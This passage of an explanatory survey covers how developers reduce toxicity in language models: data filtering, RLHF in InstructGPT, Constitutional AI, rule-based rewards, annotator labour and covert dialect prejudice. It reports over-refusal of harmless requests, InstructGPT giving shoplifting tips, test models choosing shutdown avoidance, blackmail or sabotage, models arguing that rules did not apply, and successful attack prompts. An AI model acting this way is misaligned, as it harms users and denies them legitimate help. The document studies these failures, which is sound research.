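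These models were tiny by current standards. They were trained on at most 26 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and scored about 32% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. A larger model trained on far more text might form a clear concept of toxicity from the little that gets past a filter, and adding more would then not help. The toxic text also came from a single forum, 4chan, so the models may partly have learned to recognise its slang and style. That cannot fully explain the results, because neither test consists of 4chan posts.

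The 4chan model was hardly better than the clean model at resisting deliberate attacks. Without steering, automatically generated attack prompts succeeded about 80% of the time against both. Strong steering cut this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200.

Earlier work by Welbl and colleagues, which used a larger model and a different source of text, supports part of the argument. They found that a toxicity classifier built on their most strictly filtered model was somewhat less accurate than one built on the unfiltered model, with an F1 score of 0.73 rather than 0.78.

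### Removing facts and removing attitudes

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and the models stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of malicious training on biothreat material. The researchers kept every document with fewer than two terms from a biology blocklist, which was more than 90% of all documents. In the strictest version, they dropped the rest. In another, they used a classifier to re-examine the rest in the last stage of pretraining and put the harmless ones back.

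The filtered models did no better than chance on the hardest test of biothreat knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of malicious training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

Filtering out knowledge may become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing medical text, word by word where possible, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. The largest filtered model performed about as well on medicine as a model trained on unfiltered text with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

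Filtering has also done badly against harmful behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave models of 1.7 billion parameters ordinary safety training, then trained them further on maths problems, which often weakens safety training by accident. Afterwards, a model pretrained on unfiltered web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%. The researchers suggest that the second model had never learned to recognise harm, but filtering had also removed a good deal of factual material from its training data, so the cause is not certain.

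*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also found that, before any safety training, models trained only on safe text were the least safe. The two teams overlap and used much of the same data, so their results are not fully independent.

O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation they call speculative. Knowledge such as a laboratory method is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can find nearly all of them, and a model cannot work out the method from the rest of its training data. Toxicity is a propensity that doesn't require such precise knowledge. Novels, news reports and court records contain plenty of examples of how people hurt one another, so deleting the worst forums makes a model much less inclined to produce toxic text but leaves most of the material it would need to do so. The deletion may also leave the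 model with too weak a concept of abuse for later training to work on.

The explanation fits most of these results, with two qualifications. First, a model that is ignorant of a subject is not always hard to train on it. Rathi and Radford could still teach their filtered models how to respond to medical questions. Second, filtering can change a model's propensities. It more than halved some toxicity rates in the work of Welbl and colleagues, and it lowered a different propensity in a more recent experiment.

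*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with two options, one of which served an AI's own interests, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the self-interested option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI cut this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding invented stories of well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, cut it to 9%. The stories dealt with the same scenarios as some of the questions, but the improvement was just as large on questions for which the researchers had written no stories.

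One of their results resembles Li and colleagues'. Models trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI were worse at first, but after ordinary safety training they chose the bad option less often than models trained without the stories. Choosing between two written options is very different from producing abuse, so the similarity is only suggestive.

Filters also miss some harmful training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

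In both *Alignment Pretraining* and *Safety Pretraining*, adding good examples helped more than deleting bad ones. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages as educational text that explained the harm. This lowered the share of harmful requests their model complied with from 38.8% to 33.6%. Turning the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons based on those conversations brought it to 20.0%. It fell to 8.4% when they also marked harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining and steered the finished model away from text likely to lead to the tag.

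Sam and colleagues found that steering worked best when the tags and rewritten pages were present from the start of pretraining. Without steering, models were usually safest if they learned from safe text alone for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining, before the tags and rewritten pages were introduced.

Developers who rewrite or tag harmful pages instead of deleting them still need labels to identify those pages. Maini and colleagues trained their safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 rather than by hired annotators.

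## InstructGPT: what preference training did to toxicity

Developers can also leave the pretraining data alone and correct the model afterwards. In January 2022 InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, became the default model in OpenAI's online service for developers. Researchers had already used RLHF to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and models that summarise text. InstructGPT was the first widely used general language model trained with RLHF.

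OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described its InstructGPT models as more truthful and less toxic than GPT-3. Toxicity fell only slightly, and the drop depended on what the prompt asked for. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because OpenAI tested the same model under three instructions and published all the results.

### The contractors and their task

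*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers flagged and ranked the same material, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They also asked candidates for which cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech, because the law did not allow OpenAI to hire by demographic group.

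Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. Most were under 35 and had a degree. The largest groups were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American, and nobody gave Kenyan as their nationality. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that their pay was fair, although unhappy contractors may have been less likely to reply.

The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT were a different workforce from Sama's annotators in Nairobi, and they started earlier. They wrote the examples for a first version of the model that OpenAI released in January 2021, ten months before it sent Sama any passages. Sama's annotators sorted descriptions of abuse into categories all day, while the contractors mostly dealt with ordinary requests from OpenAI's customers, such as writing a story or summarising an article. The contractors marked only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive.

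The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 or so, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs for the reward model to learn from, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors also ticked boxes for problems such as violent content or insults to a protected group, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

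Pairs of contractors agreed on which of two answers was better about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77%. Usually only one contractor ranked the answers to a given prompt, so most disagreements went undetected.

OpenAI had picked the contractors for their ability to recognise offensive text, but when they ranked answers for the training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed these priorities when they evaluated the finished models.

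### One model under three instructions

Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity with 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, but their results are not comparable with the percentages that Gehman and colleagues reported for GPT-3. Gehman and colleagues had taken equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale and looked for the worst of 25 continuations. Ouyang and colleagues had each model write one continuation, always choosing the most likely next word, and averaged Perspective's scores. They also used more of the highly toxic openings than is standard, which raised the averages.

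Each model continued the openings with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives the average scores of the largest models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column shows a version of GPT-3 trained on the contractors' written answers but not the rankings.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Trained on written answers only | InstructGPT |
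|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT had an average toxicity score 16% lower than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues describe this improvement as about 25% fewer toxic outputs, perhaps because they counted outputs above some threshold. With no instruction, InstructGPT had no advantage. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's score was 40% higher than GPT-3's.

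GPT-3's toxicity scores were almost the same with the instruction to be respectful as without it, so the model seems to have largely failed to follow it. Because training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, it became less toxic when prompted to be respectful and much more toxic when prompted to be abusive.

The contractors also rated continuations of 1,729 of the openings and confirmed that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 under the respectful instruction and about the same without it. The contractors did not rate the offensive condition, so that result depends on Perspective alone. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective on only 80% of the machine-written passages they checked by hand. But the gap is too large to dismiss as noise, and it also appeared in a smaller pair of models with six billion parameters, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 and GPT-3 0.261. In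 the smallest pair, with 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were nearly equal (0.263 and 0.250).

### Obedience, or the wrong comparisons?

One explanation is that preference training can teach a model to follow instructions but cannot give it an aversion to abuse, meaning a tendency to avoid abuse even when prompted to produce it. Another is that OpenAI did not select for this aversion in its comparisons. The InstructGPT results fit both explanations. If judges preferred answers that refused abusive requests, the trained model would start to refuse only if the second explanation were correct.

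OpenAI's account supports the second. A contractor who followed the instructions would have ranked a competent answer to a harmful request above a refusal. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT suggested hiding food in clothing and bribing an employee. Ouyang and colleagues used this example to show the effect of putting helpfulness first, and left refusal training for later work.

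The model in the table's middle column, trained only on written answers, scored 0.256 when asked to be offensive, less than GPT-3. This also suggests that most of InstructGPT's compliance with such requests came from the stage that used the rankings. The evidence is imperfect, because OpenAI started InstructGPT from a slightly different model. The contractors also liked the middle-column model's continuations least, and it may have scored low because they were short or broken.

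Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provided a better test a few weeks later. It used two separate sets of comparisons from crowdworkers, most of them in the United States. For one set, the workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or assisting with something harmful, such as a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the worse one. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

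A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, presumably because the more harmful one did what the user had asked. This is good evidence for what comparisons like OpenAI's teach. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

As their reward models would suggest, the language models trained on helpfulness alone were far easier for crowdworkers to provoke into harmful answers than those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both sets of models came from Anthropic and started from the same kind of pretrained model, so this difference is much easier to attribute to the comparisons used in training than a difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would be. Anthropic later used helpfulness-only models as the starting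 point for *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced the crowdworkers' comparisons of harm with a model's judgements.

These experiments show that preference training can teach more than obedience, but they don't establish how far the new tendency extends. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may in effect have learned to sort requests into harmless and harmful ones, then score answers differently for each. A model trained on such rewards could refuse requests that look harmful but still produce abuse when a harmful request takes an unfamiliar form.

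Harmlessness comparisons also require people to read harmful text. Anthropic warned its crowdworkers that they might find the content upsetting and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. It let them decide what counted as harmful, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

#### GPT-4

A year after InstructGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. OpenAI had added training prompts that asked for harmful content and rewarded the model for refusing them. It also acknowledged that RLHF could produce unwanted behaviour when the instructions to labellers were too vague.

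These results agree with Anthropic's but are weaker evidence about the cause, because GPT-4 was a more capable model and OpenAI changed several parts of its training at once. Obedience to harmful instructions also remained a weakness. In tests for *DecodingTrust* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were far less toxic than GPT-3 under ordinary standing instructions, but when those instructions were adversarial, nearly every opening led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts.

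### Refusing harmless requests

Ouyang and colleagues had worried that a model trained to refuse would also refuse innocent requests. Anthropic soon ran into this problem with many of its early models, which gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive. For example, they advised anyone who expressed displeasure to seek therapy.

Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the comparisons. A model can score well on harmful requests by replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful. The crowdworkers also always picked the more harmful answer, and the conversation continued from there, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few very good replies. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the user out of it. They reduced the problem by training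 on more helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others have workers choose the best answer instead.

OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-4. An early version refused to help find cheap cigarettes, responding that it could not help anyone obtain harmful products. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to classify answers according to written rules, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. The later version warned about smoking and suggested a tobacco shop or a duty-free store.

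Developers now report progress on both kinds of error. Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts related to its usage policy, and ranks Claude Opus 5 among the recent models least likely to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both handling unsafe requests safely and answering harmless ones.

Refusals can still be common in other areas. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, complex work. Separate safeguards caused these refusals by treating science questions as possible biology or cybersecurity risks and passing them to an older model. A high refusal rate of this kind is therefore weak evidence of how training against toxicity affects a model.

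### How developers measure toxicity now

RealToxicityPrompts suited models that continued text, but chatbots mostly answer requests, and the abuse that worries their developers may come several turns into a conversation. OpenAI therefore tests whether its models' answers break its policies on subjects such as hate and harassment, and reports the results in its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Another language model usually grades the answers. A rude answer may get a high Perspective score without breaking any policy, so the new figures cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

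OpenAI first tested its models on a standard set of forbidden requests, but they soon handled nearly all of them correctly. In 2025 ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web, scored perfectly for hate on that set. On a harder set based on real use, OpenAI found that 92.6% of the agent's answers were acceptable for non-violent hate and 80.3% for threatening harassment. With GPT-5, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the standard results in favour of the harder set, which has longer conversations in several languages.

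Error rates on the harder tests greatly overstate how often users encounter abuse, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI itself warns that the rates do not represent average traffic. The same caution applies to its tests of voice models, which use synthetic requests converted to speech. OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable answers in the hate category of those tests rose from 87% with its earlier voice model to 100% with GPT-Live-1.

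OpenAI also estimated how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in ordinary use, based on the kinds of conversations people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It calculated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy without output filters, which means about one violation in 2,100 answers. Users of a new model may ask for different things, but this is the most relevant of these figures for judging how often a chatbot will be abusive.

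Changes in the tests make longer trends hard to follow. For GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests because they overlapped. It found no statistically significant difference from the previous model in the merged category.

### Why a low average does not settle the question

Few people ask a chatbot for abuse, so a model that supplied it to everyone who asked would still produce it rarely in ordinary use. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, for example, InstructGPT produced sexual, violent or denigrating content about as rarely as GPT-3, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be offensive. If OpenAI had published only the customer results, the two models would have looked equally inclined to abuse, while the results with the respectful instruction would, on their own, have made InstructGPT look like a clear improvement.

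An average also does not show how failures are distributed. GPT-4's rate of 0.73% could mean that every opening had a 0.73% chance of a toxic continuation, in which case about 17% of openings would lead to at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts. It could also mean that 0.73% of openings always led to toxic text and the rest never did. In the second case, the model would reliably produce toxic text under certain conditions, and anyone who discovered them could exploit them repeatedly.

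Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model breaks the harassment policy once in 2,100 ordinary answers, a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 62% chance of finding no violations. Harder prompts produce more failures, but a set built from an old model's mistakes may not include the situations in which its successor does badly, so it can make the successor look better than it is.

Test scores can also depend on instructions outside the model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions tell the model how to behave, than when developers used it without them. Some of Mythos 5 and Fable 5's answers about suicide and self-harm were worse than before, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the website's instructions. That change doesn't protect people who use the models through a developer's product without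 the same instructions.

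## Constitutional AI: replacing human harm labels with a model's judgements

Using RLHF to train a model to refuse abusive requests requires people to read abusive answers and compare them. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method, *Constitutional AI*, that gives most of this work to a model. People still judge which answers are more helpful, but a model judges which are less harmful, following a short list of written principles that Anthropic calls a constitution. Researchers call the model's judgements AI feedback.

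### Rewriting and comparing answers

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will answer almost anything. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items such as candy and batteries. Anthropic then prompts the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and prompts it again to rewrite the answer. The rewrite advises against theft and suggests food banks.

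The researchers repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made only minor improvements. Some of the later changes were odd. In the theft example, the model's last critique was that mentioning the illegality of theft might be too intense for young children, so its last rewrite left that out. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced almost equally harmless rewrites without them. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

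The next stage is a version of RLHF. The model trained on rewrites produces two answers to each hostile prompt, and a separate feedback model, rather than a person, chooses between them. The table shows how this could produce one training pair. The principle and answers are adapted from Anthropic's examples, and the probabilities are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How to steal from a grocery store without getting caught |
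| Principle | Choose the less harmful answer, considering whether each one encourages illegal or unethical acts |
| Answer A | Advises against theft and suggests food banks |
| Answer B | Lists items that are easy to hide |
| Feedback model's choice | A with 90% probability, B with 10% |
| Training pair | A preferred to B, with a target of 0.9 |

The reward model learns from this pair much as it would from a person's choice. To match a target of 0.9 under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward must exceed B's by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, which pushed its probabilities almost to 0 or 1. The trained model then gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. In this example, that would lower the target to 0.6 and the gap between the rewards to about 0.4.

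### What people still did

People supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. They also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 hostile prompts, mostly by trying to provoke earlier models into harmful answers, and a model wrote the rest. Anthropic's researchers chose the principles in a way they admit was fairly ad hoc, and wrote examples to show the models what to do. Crowdworkers then tested the finished models.

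The feedback model took over the harmlessness comparisons, which crowdworkers had made for Anthropic's earlier models, and made one for each hostile prompt.

### Comparison with RLHF

Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of the models, making 8,135 comparisons of harmlessness and 10,274 of helpfulness. They rated the models trained with AI feedback as less harmful than those trained with RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained with AI feedback were also much less evasive. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the RLHF model replied that it was unable to respond, while a model trained with AI feedback gave ordinary career advice.

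This was not a fair comparison of human and model judges. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that avoided the subject. But the RLHF model had learned from older comparisons, made without that instruction, which had often rewarded evasion. It also had no training on rewritten answers. A separate automated score of harmfulness on 64 hostile prompts fell during training for both kinds of model. The experiment is good evidence that a model can take over comparisons of harm without making the trained model more harmful, but it doesn't show that people would have done worse with the same instructions.

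Models trained on AI feedback for too long became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The experiment worked fairly well, but critics object that a model will interpret such a vague phrase according to the views most common in its training data.

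OpenAI wanted tighter control. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a policy down into propositions, small statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the algorithm adds the results to the ordinary reward:

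total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is usually the probability of one proposition, and each w is a weight. The researchers fit the weights so that, as far as possible, a better answer scores at least 1 point higher than a worse one. Suppose the helpfulness reward is 2.0 for complying with a harmful request and 0.5 for refusing. With weights of +1.5 for refusing, −1 for judgemental language and −2 for complying, a polite refusal gets a total of 2.0, a judgemental refusal 1.0 and compliance 0.

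Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety ratings and with training for helpfulness alone. Members of the research team rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

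The F1 score combines the first two columns. Rule-based rewards scored highest, but the score is a poor guide to safety, since even the model without safety training scored higher than the one trained on human ratings. The researchers also tried 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations and checked the answers with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. It marked as unsafe 14.3% of answers from the model without safety training, 4.8% from the one trained with rule-based rewards and 1.2% from the one trained on human ratings, so a developer who cared mainly about preventing unsafe answers would still have chosen human ratings.

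The model trained on the human ratings at first refused every harmless request in the test set, because too few of the examples showed such a refusal getting a low rating. In another of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is little use to people elsewhere. Replacing the annotators with a model does not necessarily solve this problem. In a sample published with *Constitutional AI*, a model trained with AI feedback recommends an American hotline to a depressed user who has not mentioned a country.

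### Does this end the work done in Nairobi?

Sama's annotators labelled passages for filters, while these methods replace people who compare or rate a model's answers. For rule-based rewards, OpenAI still relied on a filter, a moderation classifier built much like its 2022 one, to find prompts about harmful subjects. A filter that applies a written policy is a closer substitute for the Nairobi labels than these methods are.

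AI feedback has nevertheless greatly reduced the amount of human labelling needed for preference training. Annotators scored about 27,000 answers for the human ratings, four for each of roughly 6,700 prompts. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers themselves, about 2% as many, to tune the grader's instructions for rule-based rewards.

#### Checking the judge

People still have to check the model's judgements. OpenAI's largest grader agreed with the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the next largest and 43.8% for the smallest. A grader can repeat the same mistake throughout training, not just in the answers that one annotator would rate.

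Disputed cases also need people. OpenAI had both an automatic system and human annotators decide how a model should respond to each prompt. When the system classified a prompt as safe to answer, the annotators agreed with it only 85% of the time. One remedy is a much longer definition. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a harassment definition more than 300 lines long, which a model reads in full for every conversation. This makes the labels more consistent, but someone has to notice each borderline case and decide what the rule should be.

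New languages and media create more work for people. A developer needs speakers of a language to check whether the judge recognises its insults, and people to watch videos and check how the judge assessed them. As recently as 2026, Kenyan annotators were viewing sexual footage from Meta's smart glasses.

Someone also has to test the finished model before release. *Constitutional AI* expresses the hope that developers might no longer need "an army of human red teamers", people who try to provoke harmful answers. But it also warns that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model that people have not properly observed.

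#### From general annotators to paid experts

Human training data is still in demand, but more of that demand is now for expert work. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on having professionals define good work in their fields, according to the Chinese news article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026). Mercor, a firm that recruits these professionals, says about 30,000 work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

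One Mercor worker, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, found the firm through an advertisement for writing work at $45 an hour or more, over 20 times what Sama's annotators took home. She suspected a scam and applied only after a message invited her to a few weeks later. Her first project stopped two days after she started and was soon cancelled. She then rated chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, so general rating work still exists alongside the expert tasks. Higher pay isn't universal. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the United States, lists low wages, unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protections among their problems.

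These accounts cover annotation of all kinds, so they don't show how many people still read abuse for a living. The number needed per model has probably fallen. But if models label the easy cases and people label the rest, the remaining annotators may see more abuse in each shift, as can happen with active learning. Annotators who are no longer needed would avoid the harm but lose the income, and the lost income is what upset Sama's annotators when the OpenAI work ended.

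### Do reasons generalise better than labels?

Replacing human judges with a model does little by itself to settle whether preference training only masks abuse. Once the feedback model has made its comparisons, the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF, and the formula for the ideal trained model does not depend on who made the comparisons.

Training on rewritten answers first does matter, because it produces a new reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model gave a toxic reply 10% of the time, and a reward gap of 3 reduced that to about 0.55%. If training on rewrites had first lowered the 10% to 1%, the same gap would leave about 0.05%. That would be a large improvement for users, but the training on rewrites might itself have masked the tendency to give toxic replies without removing it.

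A better argument against masking is that written principles can include reasons. A label marks an answer as bad without giving a reason, so a model may learn to avoid only answers that look similar. A reason could also cover situations that nobody thought to label.

Anthropic now bases its training on this idea. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains why it wants its model Claude to behave in certain ways and keeps strict rules for only a few high-stakes matters. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. In the document, Anthropic calls it the final authority on Claude's character but acknowledges that the model's behaviour may fall short of it. A critic in Lawfare objects to the document's talk of virtue and wisdom, arguing that this distorts what the model is and makes it easier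 to trust.

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%.

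Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well, even though these conversations were quite unlike the test. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test. It almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. One would expect this if training on the right actions had mostly masked the problem.

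The reasons given for a preference can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on the same preferences for certain cheeses. One model had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to America. After the cheese training, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

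They then compared bare safety rules with two longer versions of equal length, one with reasons and one with more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting the rules to excuse harm. One model did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with reasons. Some of the benefit therefore comes from describing the rules more fully, even without reasons.

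Teaching models the reasons for their rules added little protection against training that rewarded bad behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught some models rules alone and others the same rules with reasons, then rewarded them all for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Both groups learned to answer these requests more slowly than a model that had never been taught the rules, but ended up almost as harmful. Before most of their harmful answers, they wrote arguments that the rules did not apply.

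The model in that experiment was given an odd reason to avoid harm, namely that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Better reasons might have held up better. The experiment also tested durability, whereas Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and giving reasons could help with one but not the other. None of the three studies measured toxic language, which a model can produce in a single sentence without weighing any dilemma.

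## Prejudice about dialect in models that speak politely about race

A model can stop producing slurs and still judge people unfairly by their dialect when nobody has mentioned their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found in their Nature paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described Black people favourably but associated speakers of African American English with words like "aggressive" and "rude". They concluded that human feedback had hidden the models' racism without removing it. The paper makes one of the most direct arguments that preference training masks a disposition, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the prejudice exists.

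### The matched guise method

Sociolinguists have used the matched guise test since 1960 to measure attitudes that people may not admit to. Listeners hear the same message in two accents or languages and describe each speaker, so any difference in the descriptions should reflect their attitudes to the two groups.

Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standardised American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each tweet into prompts such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered each of 37 adjectives as the next word. The prompts never named a race. The score for an adjective is

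association = average of log(probability after African American English / probability after standardised English)

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 1.2% after the African American English version of a tweet and 1.0% after the other version, that pair would contribute log(1.2), or about 0.18. Adjectives that are likely after both versions get no advantage, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

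The researchers also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in the two dialects. This sample is more realistic, since people who speak differently often write about different things, but it no longer isolates the effect of dialect.

Even the paired tweets did not always match in meaning. In examples from the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), one translation replaces the n-word with "a guy", and another changes "finna", which means "about to", to "finally". Such differences could affect a model's judgement for reasons other than grammar. They are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because single features such as "ain't" or a missing "is" also evoked the stereotypes. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain it either.

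### Adjectives, jobs and trials

The main tests covered twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. To measure open prejudice, the researchers replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white". The table lists the top five adjectives for three models, including GPT-3, which the researchers tested separately.

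| Model | Asked openly about Black people | Given African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

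The models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that people reported in the human studies, including the one from 1933. Their open stereotypes, except GPT-2's, were more positive than any in those studies.

The researchers then had the models match speakers with 84 occupations. The models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with any occupation, and least likely to match them with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. The jobs most associated with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. Across the models, occupations more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, but for GPT-3.5 the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers could not run the same analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI restricted access to its probabilities. The evidence about job prestige therefore comes mostly from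 models without human feedback.

In the hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement. One set of prompts asked whether to convict or acquit someone of an unspecified crime, and another asked whether to sentence a murderer to life or death. The table gives the share of harsher decisions for tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standardised American English (SAE).

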